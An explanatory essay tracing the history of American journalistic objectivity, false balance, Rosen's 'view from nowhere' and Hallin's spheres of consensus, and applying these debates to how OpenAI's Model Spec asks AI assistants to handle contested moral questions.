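# Journalistic objectivity and false balance as a precedent for how AI assistants answer moral questions

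## What newsroom objectivity and the OpenAI Model Spec ask for

Journalistic objectivity is the professional norm under which American reporters have promised, since about the 1920s, to keep their own opinions out of the news. The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out how it wants its AI models to behave. It instructs them to approach questions objectively by default. Both norms pose the same practical difficulty, because anyone who wants to give both sides of a question must first know whether it has two sides worth giving. Newspapers have made that judgment in public for a century, often badly, so their record is useful to anyone writing rules for an AI assistant. OpenAI prefers a legal analogy, comparing the Spec to a written constitution and the case law that grows around it, so the comparison with newsrooms has to be argued for and tested.

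### Five words and one news story

People use objectivity, neutrality, balance, fairness and impartiality almost as synonyms, but a single story can show how they differ. In the early 1950s Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, falsely claimed to have a list of communists in the State Department. Dan Kennedy, a journalism teacher who runs the blog *Media Nation*, writes that the press reported such charges deadpan for years, reasoning that its job was to tell the country what a United States senator was saying.

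Suppose a reporter has McCarthy's latest charge against a named official and a few hours until deadline. Objectivity is the discipline of checking and reporting facts so that the reporter's own views do not decide the result. To be objective, she would ask to see the list, look for evidence against the official and print what she finds, however much she dislikes communists or McCarthy. Neutrality means declining to take a side, so she would report that the senator made the charge without assessing whether it is true. If she also gives the official's denial as much space and respect as the charge, her report is balanced.

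Fairness to the people in the story requires the reporter to give the official a chance to answer before the paper prints his name, and to report his answer accurately, though a short paragraph may be enough for that. Impartiality means applying the same standards to both parties. She can test hers by asking whether she would have examined a Democrat's list just as hard.

A story that gives a charge and its denial equal length is neutral and balanced, and it may treat everyone in it fairly, but readers still don't learn whether McCarthy has a list. In a memo that Kennedy quotes, Palmer Hoyt, the editor of *The Denver Post*, instead told his staff to remind readers, whenever McCarthy made a wild accusation, that the senator's name was "synonymous with poor documentation and irresponsible conduct". A story written to that instruction is not neutral about McCarthy. It is objective if the senator's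 record supports the description, and impartial if Hoyt would have attached the same warning to any official with the same record. Hoyt did describe the problem as one of "reckless impulsive officials" in general. Kennedy found the memo in an authorised history of the *Post* by one of its own staff, which may exaggerate the paper's heroism, though the instruction itself is clear.

### Where the American norm came from

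In *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, the historian of journalism Michael Schudson (2001) describes a norm under which journalists separate facts from values, report only the facts, keep a cool tone, and fairly represent each leading side in a political controversy. So "objectivity", as journalists use the word, covers neutrality and something close to balance as well as checking facts. Much of the later dispute comes from people focusing on different parts of the norm.

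Printers argued for neutrality long before reporters did. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1731 that when people differ, both sides should get a hearing, and that printers therefore cheerfully serve all contending writers who pay them well. Schudson reads this as a tradesman's way of avoiding responsibility for what he printed. Franklin still exercised editorial judgment, though he denied it, by refusing contributions that attacked people's characters. In the nineteenth century most papers were openly partisan. As late as the 1890s, a Republican paper would describe its own party's rallies as "monster meetings" and often leave out the Democrats'.

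Schudson doubts the usual technical and commercial explanations for the change, which are that the telegraph encouraged terse factual prose and that publishers wanted readers from both parties. Partisanship was still blatant in 1900, a generation after wire copy had filled the papers. It also sold very well, as William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer showed, in a market that grew from 3.5 million daily readers in 1880 to 33 million in 1920. More basically, he objects that a habit can be widespread without being a moral rule, just as most people like ice cream but nobody reproaches those who don't.

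His own explanation is that by the 1920s reporters had a shared occupational identity to defend and wanted to set themselves apart from the press agents and propagandists who had multiplied during and after the First World War. Editors also wanted a rule for keeping junior staff in line. At its first convention, the American Society of Newspaper Editors, founded in 1922–23, adopted a code that included the line "News reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind."

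Walter Lippmann, later a famous political columnist, made the intellectual case for objectivity. In 1920 he and Charles Merz criticised the press, *The New York Times* above all, for its coverage of the Russian Revolution. Newspapers had led readers to expect the Bolsheviks to fall because journalists hoped they would. The journalists were, in words that Kennedy quotes, "seeing not what was, but what men wished to see". Quoting more people might not have fixed this, since the fault lay in how reporters weighed what they had. Lippmann wanted journalists to share a method, as scientists do, and to train in a discipline where "the ideal of objective testimony is cardinal". A reporter could follow that method and still reach a firm conclusion and print it.

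The sociologist Gaye Tuchman gave a less flattering account in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), which drew on her observation of reporters at work. A reporter on deadline often cannot verify a claim, but she can nearly always find someone who denies it. Tuchman saw quoting both sides as a way for the reporter to protect herself from criticism by editors, politicians and libel lawyers. Her account fits the McCarthy coverage well, since reporters could not establish by deadline whether an official was secretly a communist but could telephone him for a denial.

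Schudson agrees that objectivity helped to fend off libel suits and discipline subordinates, but holds that by the 1920s it had become a real moral code. Both accounts can be true, since people may sincerely believe in a rule that is also convenient. But checking a claim takes more work than collecting two quotations about it, so a newsroom under pressure tends to keep the quotations and drop the checking. It ends up with the posture that the press critic Jay Rosen later named the "view from nowhere".

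The two meanings of objectivity still conflict. In 2019 Walter Hussman, publisher of the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, wrote that he had heard a prominent journalist reject the "false equivalency" of presenting both sides and say her job was to determine the truth and share it. He decided to tell his readers that his paper disagreed. Kennedy calls Hussman's view a caricature of objectivity. It is a caricature of what Lippmann meant, but it has considerable historical support as a description of what many American newsrooms practised.

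### What the Model Spec is

OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec and evaluates them against it, but explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the document is meant mainly for people. Publishing it lets users who dislike an answer tell whether it is a mistake or the intended behaviour. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models currently do, and OpenAI concedes that the models do not yet fully match it. A quotation from the Spec is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, much as a newspaper's code of ethics is evidence of what its editors want. Checking whether the models or the newspaper meet those standards requires examining what they produce.

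OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec in May 2024. Its default behaviours, which the assistant follows unless the developer or user asks for something else, already included "Assume an objective point of view", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. With the second main version, in February 2025, OpenAI released the text into the public domain and announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post for every update.

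OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists several later revisions. The 27 October 2025 version expanded the guidance on mental health and on users' emotional reliance on the assistant. The 18 August 2026 version clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because a habit of balance does harm when a question rests on a false premise. Someone who asks why the people on McCarthy's list escaped prosecution needs to hear what was wrong with the list before hearing two views on why they weren't prosecuted.

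The newest version of the Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version also drops most of the detailed style rules and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged".

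That ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, is the core of the document. A model can receive conflicting instructions from OpenAI, from developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and from users. The 2024 version ranked the platform, meaning OpenAI, above developers, and developers above users. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the top level "root" and placed it above a separate "system" level. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority, ranked from strongest to weakest (OpenAI, 2025).

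| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can set them aside | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody | No help with building biological or nuclear weapons |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI only | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The business building the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can explicitly replace the defaults | A shop's chatbot discusses only the shop's goods |
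| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults in the Spec | Users and developers can replace the defaults, but only explicitly | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Users and developers, even by implication | No swearing, until someone asks for a realistic pirate |

Objectivity sits on the fourth level, so a user can override it with an explicit request. A user who asks whether McCarthy's list was real should get an objective answer, but if the same user asks for a speech in McCarthy's defence, the model can write one. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newest version also lets the model take a side when asked. OpenAI does not want the model to guess from a user's tone that they admire McCarthy and tilt its answer to suit them. It says such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".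 OpenAI also promises never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity intentionally, though other companies that build on its models can explicitly set a point of view within the safety limits.

### Facts, morals and the decision that comes first

Evidence can settle the factual question of whether McCarthy had a list of communists, regardless of how anyone feels about communism. But two people who agree on all the facts about a government's dismissal of a clerk for belonging to the Communist Party can still disagree about whether it was morally wrong.

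OpenAI relies on much the same distinction when it explains why an intelligent model still needs detailed rules. It argues that intelligence can often replace such rules in mathematics, but that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Because this claim is about agreement, a moral question could still have a right answer that some people reject. The Spec also leaves some room for right answers. By default the assistant takes no stance on moral questions, but it states plainly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong.

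Many real questions mix the two kinds. Whether the clerk was a security risk depends partly on what he did and partly on how much danger justifies ruining a career. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* proposed that a model should separate the empirical claims from the value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". This is a sensible first step that good reporters take, and it would have stopped a newspaper from treating the existence of the list as a matter of opinion. But someone still has to say which of the value judgments reasonable people disagree about.

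More precise definitions face the same requirement. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, rejects the word "objectivity" as too incoherent to use and proposes a test called maximum equal approval. When someone asks about a controversial topic, the AI should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. An answer approved by 70 percent of each side would meet the second condition, but one approved by 95 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other would not. Approval is far easier to measure than objectivity. But the test starts from a controversial topic with identifiable sides, and McCarthy's list was controversial. His devoted supporters would have rated an honest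 answer about it poorly.

So a rule of balance does not specify which questions it covers. Before an editor or an assistant can apply it, someone has to sort questions into contested ones, where the speaker presents several views and endorses none, and settled ones, where the speaker states the answer. Treating a settled question as contested produces false balance, in which two sides look comparable although the evidence or the moral reasons are not. The opposite mistake presents one party's opinion as fact. Reporters who gave McCarthy's charges and the denials equal room had already sorted the question, perhaps without noticing, and so had Hoyt when he wrote his memo. Editors do this sorting at a newspaper, while OpenAI does it first when it writes the Spec, and the model then does it in each conversation.

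## The "view from nowhere" and the defence of objectivity

Deciding which questions are open requires judgment, but American newsrooms have long told readers that their reporters bring no views to the news. Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, calls this claim to authority the "view from nowhere". In *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (2011), a post on his blog PressThink, he wrote that the profession "went awry" when it began to adopt this stance. Rosen supports checking facts and reporting things the reporter would rather weren't true, but he objects to journalists asking the public to believe them on the grounds that they have no viewpoint.

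### Rosen's argument

Rosen set out the argument most fully in a question-and-answer post on the same blog in 2010. He starts by arguing that newspapers say their reporters have no politics in order to win trust, since readers of every party can supposedly believe people with no stake in the outcome.

The claim also works as a defence against charges of bias, which editors expect. A reporter who places herself midway between Republicans and Democrats can treat complaints from both as proof that she got the story right. Rosen thinks this is a bad habit, because both parties may be complaining about a story that is wrong.

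Rosen's next premise is that journalists use the claim to seek universal legitimacy, which they implicitly deny to anyone who admits to a position. By this reasoning, an activist who has studied police shootings for ten years has a point of view, but the reporter who calls her for a quote does not.

His remaining premise is that the claim is false, because every story rests on choices that express a view. Suppose a city council votes to cut the police budget. An editor chooses to cover that vote and skip the school board. The reporter chooses whether to lead with the crime figures or the money saved, whether to call the police union or the residents first, and whether to write "cut" or "reallocate", the word the mayor's office prefers. She may have no opinion about police budgets, but she can't make these choices without some idea of what matters.

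Rosen therefore concludes that newsrooms ask for trust on the basis of a false claim. He wants journalists to disclose their perspectives instead. He thinks a reporter who forms a view by digging, verifying and mastering a subject loses no authority by stating it, and may gain some.

The phrase comes from *The View from Nowhere*, a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which asks how a person can combine her own perspective with an objective conception of the world that includes her and her perspective. Nagel thinks people become more objective in steps. A swimmer finds a lake cold, remembers that she has just left a hot shower, and then reads a thermometer, and each step depends less on her particular situation. Nagel values this process, although he thinks nobody can complete it and that the objective picture always leaves something out, such as what the cold feels like to her. He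 uses the phrase for an ambition that people can partly achieve, while Rosen uses it for a pose in which a journalist claims to have reached an objective view without taking the steps. Rosen knows the difference, and agrees with Nagel that people can step back from where they started, though never from every starting point at once.

### Lowery and "moral clarity"

Wesley Lowery, a reporter who has twice won the Pulitzer Prize, argued in a June 2020 *New York Times* op-ed that the supposed absence of a viewpoint was in practice the viewpoint of white editors and readers. He was writing during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. As the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported in *Objectivity isn't a magic wand* (2020), Lowery described objective journalism as resting on "a pyramid of subjective decision-making" about which stories, sources and facts to use. He shared Rosen's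 premise that journalism involves such choices, but added that the people making them were mostly white.

He also described how this affects word choice. Editors try to predict whether a sentence will look objective to an imaginary reader, whom they assume to be white. So they print "racially charged" where the evidence supports "racist", and "officer-involved shooting", a phrase from police press offices, where "police shooting" would be shorter and clearer. An editor can do this while believing she has kept opinion out of the paper.

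*A Test of the News* (Lowery, 2023) adds a history of employers using objectivity against their staff. In 1935 the Associated Press fired a reporter, Morris Watson, saying his work was not objective. The National Labor Relations Board and the Supreme Court both found that the agency's real aim was to stop him organising a union. Lowery also notes that the industry called its work objective while some papers justified lynchings and some in the South refused to cover the civil rights movement. He wants newsrooms that reflect the country's diversity and proposes six working methods: rigour, fairness, context, transparency, nuance and clarity.

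The op-ed's phrase "moral clarity" drew most of the criticism. Lowery used it to ask reporters for plain language, so that when a politician uses racist stereotypes, they would call them racist and show the evidence. Tom Rosenstiel, co-author of a standard journalism textbook, replied on Twitter that journalists who took refuge in subjectivity would trust their opinions more than genuine inquiry. Martin Baron, who edited *The Boston Globe* and then *The Washington Post*, objected that any side can claim moral authority on any issue. "The Crusaders thought they had moral clarity, for God's sake," he told an audience at Harvard, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Warning for journalists* (2024).

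Lowery says his critics invented the position they attack. In *On journalistic "objectivity"*, published in his newsletter six years after the op-ed, he denies proposing to replace objectivity with anything and says their best evidence is one sentence from a Twitter thread. The op-ed supports him. In it, he asked reporters to seek out people they disagree with and to ask hard questions of people they agree with, which is consistent with Lippmann's thinking.

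Still, Baron's objection identifies a gap in Lowery's argument. Lowery compares the journalist's task to reporting that it is raining in Washington, which should leave nobody neutral about whether the ground is wet. But whether a politician's remark was racist depends partly on a value judgment. Lowery's own example is easy because Donald Trump told a group of congresswomen, most of them born in the United States, to "go back" to the countries they came from. The weight of the evidence settles that case for anyone who accepts an ordinary definition of racism. It doesn't settle abortion, which Baron mentions, because that dispute is over the moral standard itself.

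Baron has moral commitments too. In *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism* (2024), an excerpt from his 2023 memoir, he lists a "moral core" for the press that includes defending democracy and opposing intolerance and hate. The example of the Crusaders shows that confident people can be wrong, but Baron evidently thinks journalists can be confident about some things, and he and Lowery disagree about how many.

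### The defence of objectivity as a method

Bill Kovach and Rosenstiel start their defence of objectivity from the premise that reporters have biases. Their textbook, *The Elements of Journalism*, returns to the original idea of a common method, which Lippmann had championed. In *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, an extract from the book, they write, "The method is objective, not the journalist." Medical researchers reason similarly when they hide from themselves which patients received the real drug. They still hope that the drug works, but the hope can't affect how they score the results.

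Kovach and Rosenstiel regard the neutral tone of news writing as a device, not a principle. They say it is often helpful, but that without verification it is "a veneer covering something hollow". In their view, a journalist who picks sources to voice her own opinion and then writes the story in a neutral tone is practising deception. Rosen could agree with all of this, but he wants reporters to disclose their viewpoints, while Kovach and Rosenstiel want reporters to control for them. Kovach and Rosenstiel do also tell reporters to be open about their methods and motives.

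Baron also argues that journalists should be consistent. They expect judges, police officers, doctors and scientists to be objective, and expose them when they aren't, so they should demand the same of themselves. The comparison works well against anyone who equates objectivity with neutrality, since an objective judge still convicts people and an objective doctor doesn't offer two diagnoses for balance. It works less well against Rosen's point about choices. Most judges rule on the cases that come before them, while an editor chooses which stories to cover, and she can't use a method of testing claims to decide which claims are worth a reporter's time.

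A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, prefers the word "independence", by which he means following the facts wherever they lead. His best evidence is two stories. In the first, a *Times* reporter met four young Rohingya sisters in a refugee camp who said that soldiers from Myanmar had burned their home, killed their mother and taken their father. After days of further checking, she found that little of this was true. The family was intact, and the girls had learned that orphans were more likely to get help. In the second, an aid convoy burned at the Venezuelan border in 2019. Foreign leaders blamed President Nicolás Maduro's forces, but video reviewed by the *Times* suggested that a protester's stray petrol bomb had started the fire.

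In Sulzberger's (2023) account of both cases in *Journalism's Essential Value*, the paper had already documented the larger wrong, and checking still overturned the particular story everyone expected. This is good evidence for verification but weaker evidence for having no viewpoint, because a reporter who openly declared her sympathy for the Rohingya could have made the same discovery if she had kept checking. Sulzberger also says reporters needn't be blank slates.

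Sulzberger also sorts questions much as the previous section described. He considers it settled that climate change is a fact, that racism is wrong and that people shouldn't be tortured. He considers it open what to do about climate change and which methods of coercion are acceptable in a war zone. The torture example shows how hard the sorting is, because anyone who thinks a given method of coercion is torture will say Sulzberger has already settled that it is unacceptable. When in doubt, he would treat a serious political dispute as open, since journalists have often treated questions as settled too early. He cites Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction and the quick dismissal of the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Lowery also cites the coverage before the Iraq War, but blames reporters' reliance on unnamed officials. Both explanations fit, and better checking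 would have helped with either problem.

Sulzberger is less persuasive on whether journalists should announce their biases. He warns that doing so can give them false confidence that their opinions are fundamental truths, and he cites Fox News as his example of unchecked advocacy. But Fox advertised itself as "Fair and Balanced" for about two decades, so it is a poor test of what happens when an outlet admits its standpoint.

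### Which premises survive

Rosen's account of what newsrooms gain from claiming to have no view holds up well, partly because his opponents concede much of it. Sulzberger writes that newsrooms cared about appearing independent as well as being independent, and his account of why they quoted every side is close to Tuchman's. A commercial motive appears as early as 1911, in a textbook that Lowery quotes, where the journalism professor Charles G. Ross advised that "No paper can afford to offend a large group of readers."

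The premise about legitimacy also survives, since editors treated only some journalists' backgrounds as a source of bias. Sulzberger concedes that news organisations sometimes wrongly suggested that minority journalists couldn't fairly cover issues crucial to their own communities, and rarely asked whether white men could fairly cover white men.

Nobody in this debate denies that stories rest on choices, but a choice can show judgment without favouring a side. An editor who puts an abortion ruling on the front page has judged it important, but readers can't tell from this which side she is on, and she may have no settled opinion. The claim that journalists bring no judgment to the news is therefore false, but a critic still has to examine a particular story to show that it leans one way.

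This distinction has practical consequences for staff. In May 2021 the Associated Press fired Emily Wilder, a newly hired 22-year-old, after she posted opinions on Twitter about fighting between Israel and Hamas, a subject she didn't cover. *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism*, an essay by the historian David Greenberg defending the norm, recounts that the agency bars employees from airing political opinions for fear of damaging its reputation for objectivity. If objectivity belongs to the method, Wilder's posts were no evidence about her reporting, and Lowery would judge journalists only by their edited and published work. The agency's best reply is that readers can't watch journalists apply the method, so they judge it by the people. That is a reasonable worry about reputation, but making this reply means conceding Rosen's point that a reputation for objectivity depends partly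 on appearing to have no views.

ASU News' *Can a journalist be trustworthy without being 'objective'?* (2023) describes a 2023 report by Leonard Downie, who ran *The Washington Post* before Baron, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News. They argued that "objectivity" may have lost its relevance and offered newsrooms a "playbook" for trustworthy reporting instead.

### What journalists and the public want

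The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked both journalists and the public the underlying question in 2022. Gottfried, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Journalists Sense Turmoil in Their Industry Amid Continued Passion for Their Work*, surveyed 11,889 working American journalists online between 16 February and 17 March. They had no complete list of American journalists to sample from, so they assembled more than 160,000 names from commercial databases and other lists, and weighted the answers to match that group. Pew also surveyed 9,388 adults between 7 and 13 February, from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses.

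Pew asked whether journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, or whether not every side always deserves it. Among journalists, 55 percent said not every side always deserves equal coverage, and 44 percent said journalists should always strive to give it. Among the public, only 22 percent said not every side always deserves it, and 76 percent said journalists should always strive to give it. The groups in the table come from the follow-up analysis, *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'*.

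| Group | Always strive for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| All journalists | 44% |
| Journalists whose audience leans left | 30% |
| Journalists with a politically mixed audience | 49% |
| Journalists whose audience leans right | 57% |
| All US adults | 76% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 68% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 87% |
| Adults with a great deal or fair amount of trust in news | 66% |
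| Adults with little or no trust in news | 84% |

Journalists were much more united about keeping their own views out of their reporting, which 82 percent endorsed, although 43 percent said journalists are often unable to do it. So most journalists still hold the ideal that Rosen attacks, even though a narrow majority has dropped the rule of equal space that people often confuse with it.

The figures also suggest that the bid for trust meets a real demand, strongest among the people who trust the news least. They don't show that equal coverage would win those people over. The question was also abstract, so someone who favours equal coverage for "every side" may be picturing an election and might answer differently about Holocaust denial. Pew didn't separate disputes over facts from disputes over values, the distinction that most changes the case for balance.

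### Whether disclosure raises trust

Many journalists and academics hope that openness will repair trust. The working theory, according to Latvala's (2023) guide to transparency for journalists, is that audiences will trust journalism more if they can see how it is made. This is openness about method, whereas Rosen proposes openness about standpoint, so an experiment on one may provide little evidence about the other.

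On method, the results conflict. Some experiments have found that readers rate an outlet as more credible when it explains why and how it covered a story. Koliska (2022), in *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online*, ran two experiments and concluded that transparency in its current form may not raise trust, partly because people who say they value it struggle to notice or remember it. There is a similar problem with disclosing the use of AI in writing the news, which can reduce readers' trust, according to recent studies cited by Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*

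Sharing personal details about journalists does little to increase readers' trust. The University of Texas's Center for Media Engagement showed 634 people a biography of an invented science reporter. Nieman Lab reported that a personal photograph and details made readers feel they knew him better but didn't change their attitudes to the news organisation. In a study described by the American Press Institute, personal details in a journalist's Twitter profile made people like the journalist more but didn't affect credibility. Those disclosures were minor, though, and revealing a fondness for dogs is quite different from revealing a position on abortion.

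The experiments closest to Rosen's proposal are discouraging. In an online experiment with 222 people, Tandoc and Thomas (2017), in *Readers value objectivity over transparency*, found that readers rated objective articles as more credible and more newsworthy than opinionated ones, and rated articles without transparency as more credible than transparent ones. Kevin Elliott and colleagues tested scientists who disclosed their values before giving a conclusion. Disclosure didn't make the scientists more credible and sometimes made them less so, according to Nautilus' *Should Scientists Publish Their Personal Biases?*

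Nobody has shown that disclosing a standpoint raises trust, and the limited evidence suggests that it lowers it. However, these experiments measure reactions to a single article or statement, and Rosen might expect a reporter to earn authority over years. Lower trust may also be the right result. Readers who learn that a reporter strongly supports one side, and then read her story more carefully, are better informed even if they trust it less. Honesty could still justify disclosure, but the studies so far don't support adopting it to win readers over.

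### An assistant that says it has no opinion

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant what it thinks of affirmative action, an example the Model Spec also uses. The assistant replies "I don't have opinions on that" and summarises the arguments. Rosen's analysis applies easily here. The reply encourages supporters and opponents to trust the summary equally, protects the company from accusations of bias, and implies that the summary stands above the people whose arguments it contains. Yet the summary depends on choices about which arguments to include, which to put first, and whether to call the policy a "preference" or a "remedy". Either the company or the model has also decided to summarise this question rather than answer it, since the same assistant should say plainly that slavery was wrong.

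The reply "I don't have opinions on that" is in one respect more misleading than a reporter's claim to have no politics. Readers know that a reporter probably votes, so they can discount her claim. Most users have no such knowledge of a language model, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can have opinions at all. But a model can give slanted answers without having opinions in the full human sense, because training makes some answers more likely than others. If a model picked the same side nine times out of ten when told to choose, the reply would mislead users whether or not the model had opinions in that sense.

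Kovach and Rosenstiel defend objectivity as a quality of the journalist's method, not of the journalist, which suggests a better reply. The assistant could say that people who agree on the facts still disagree about affirmative action, and that it will set out the main positions without choosing between them. A user can check whether an important position is missing, and a tester can reverse the politics of the question to see whether the assistant treats it differently.

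Rosen's remedy would go further by having the assistant state which way it leans. The evidence about disclosure suggests that OpenAI couldn't count on this to gain trust. Rosen also wanted journalists to share views grounded in their reporting, whereas a model's leaning may be an accident of its training data. Publishing the rules is closer to disclosing a method, and it at least shows users which questions OpenAI wants treated as open. A user who thinks affirmative action is plainly just, or plainly unjust, can then see that OpenAI has classed it as contested and ask why.

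## How newsrooms decide which questions are open

Newspapers seldom publish rules for when a story should give two sides or only one. Editors decide most cases by habit, and scholars have had to infer that habit from what the papers printed. The best-known inference comes from Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of the complete *New York Times* coverage of the Vietnam War from 1961 to 1965 and hundreds of television reports from 1965 to 1973. Hallin found that news organisations stayed close to official views throughout the war, contrary to the belief of many Americans that hostile reporters had cost the country a victory. He drew a diagram to explain how reporters could do this and still think of themselves as objective.

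### Hallin's three spheres

The diagram is a small circle inside a larger one. The small circle is the sphere of consensus, which contains the things everyone supposedly accepts, or what Americans call "motherhood and apple pie." Reporters have no duty to seek out opponents of these things and may openly celebrate them. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and where reporters owe objectivity and balance. Outside the larger circle is the sphere of deviance, which contains people and views that journalists and mainstream politicians think unworthy of a hearing. Reporters ignore them, or expose and condemn them.

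When a newsroom treats one answer to a question as consensus, it often treats the opposite answer as deviant. If everyone in a newsroom accepts that the United States is defending freedom in Vietnam, a protester who denies it looks deviant, and editors who ignore her have settled the question without printing an argument about it. The Federal Communications Commission drew such a line openly. Its Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to air contrasting views on public issues, but the commission added that it did not intend to make time available to communists, as Thayer (1994) notes in his summary of Hallin, *Media Role in Vietnam War, Pt. 3 of 6*.

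Different newsrooms can also put the same event in different spheres. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson launched a "peace offensive", a diplomatic campaign to bring North Vietnam to negotiations. The leading newspapers mostly took official statements at face value but also put criticism from Congress on their front pages. Television reporters called the campaign "our" peace offensive and described it as a struggle between American good and Hanoi's evil. In Hallin's terms, the newspapers treated the policy as legitimate controversy, though only just, while television treated it as consensus.

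Rosen (2009) calls this the most useful diagram he has found for understanding American journalism, largely because journalists don't know they do what it describes. They believe they work almost entirely in the middle region, so a question can cross a boundary without anyone announcing or defending the move. Rosen imagines the producers of a political talk show having to explain in a press release why they now invite a Christian broadcaster but never a particular left-wing one. He thinks that very often they couldn't give a reason.

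The diagram only describes where journalists put a question. It gives no help with where the question belongs.

### Vietnam before and after officials disagreed

Early in the ground war in Vietnam, most American coverage supported the war. The historian Chester Pach, in *The US News Media and Vietnam*, describes reporters who stressed the bravery of American troops and commonly wrote of "our" planes and "the Reds". In July 1966 the ABC anchor Howard K. Smith told a prime-time audience, "It is entirely good what we're doing in Vietnam." The networks prized impartiality, so Smith probably didn't see the purpose of the war as a question with two sides.

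The tone of coverage changed as the war went on. In August 1967 the *Times* and CBS reported on consecutive days that the war was a stalemate. The following February, after communist forces had attacked more than 150 places almost at once in the Tet Offensive, Walter Cronkite of CBS visited Vietnam and told viewers that the United States was "mired in stalemate". Pach finds that Cronkite's analysis closely resembled what American officials were telling one another, although people often credit him with turning Americans against the war. In an interview, Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War* (2018), Hallin called the media "more followers than leaders" and said that they followed the public and the troops as well as policymakers, who increasingly thought the war unwinnable.

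Some reporters were critical much earlier. In 1962 and 1963 Homer Bigart and David Halberstam of the *Times* described a failing South Vietnamese government while officials in Washington and Saigon professed optimism. These stories challenge Hallin's account less than they seem to, because the reporters shared the consensus about the war's goal and were arguing about means, on which officials already disagreed. According to Pach, the young correspondents in Saigon never questioned the goal of stopping communism and wanted stronger American action. Some of their harshest material also came from officials, such as an American military adviser's description of one South Vietnamese operation as "a miserable damn performance."

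A 1965 CBS report by Morley Safer fits the spheres less well. Safer filmed marines burning the huts of a village where they had found only old men, women and children. President Johnson was furious, and the Pentagon pressed CBS to replace Safer, but CBS refused. Pach calls such stories exceptional, but they show that the spheres describe a strong tendency from which a determined reporter could sometimes depart.

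Hallin traces much of the tendency to the norm of objectivity. Challenging a president's account of a war seemed to require a value judgment that reporting it accurately did not. Tom Wicker, who covered the White House for the *New York Times* during part of the war, recalled, "We had not yet been taught to question the President" (quoted in *The Uncensored War*, the Los Angeles Times' review of Hallin's book).

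### Bennett's indexing thesis

Hallin's account leaves it unclear how an editor can tell which sphere a question is in. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that editors follow a rule of thumb and "index" the range of views in news and editorials to the range in mainstream government debate. A lone senator doesn't widen the range much, because journalists look to prominent officials and to blocs with enough power to affect the outcome.

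The thesis can be tested. If it is right, critics outside government should appear in the news as credible sources while powerful officials disagree over a policy, and disappear once the officials stop disagreeing, even if the public still agrees with the critics and nobody has answered their arguments. Views outside the range held by officials should reach the news mainly through coverage of protests and arrests, which puts those views in a bad light. Bennett expected the pattern to hold most consistently in military, foreign and economic policy, and less consistently on subjects such as civil liberties.

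He tested the thesis on President Ronald Reagan's policy of funding the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Two coders read summaries of all 2,148 news articles and opinion pieces that the *Times* index listed under Nicaragua from January 1983 to mid-October 1986. They recorded who expressed each opinion on the policy and which side it took. Of the 889 opinions in news articles, 604 came from American officials and official bodies, and only 139 from Americans outside government. On average, polls showed that almost 60 percent of the public opposed the policy, but references to polls appeared just 30 times.

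For three years a majority in the House of Representatives had resisted military aid. In spring 1986 the White House and its allies accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and the House reversed itself, which created something like a natural experiment. Opposition from Congress fell from 19 percent of all opinions in the news to 5 percent. Opposition on the paper's editorial and op-ed pages dropped to the bottom of its previous range, although three regular columnists kept attacking the policy. Across the 17 periods into which Bennett divided the coverage, the correlation between congressional and editorial opposition was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion.

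A weakness of the test is that Bennett measured opposition in Congress by how often the *Times* reported it. The House approved the aid by 221 votes to 209, so nearly half its members still objected while the *Times* reported their objections less and less. This arguably makes the result more troubling, because editors seem to have followed the side that could win and treated a close vote as settling the question.

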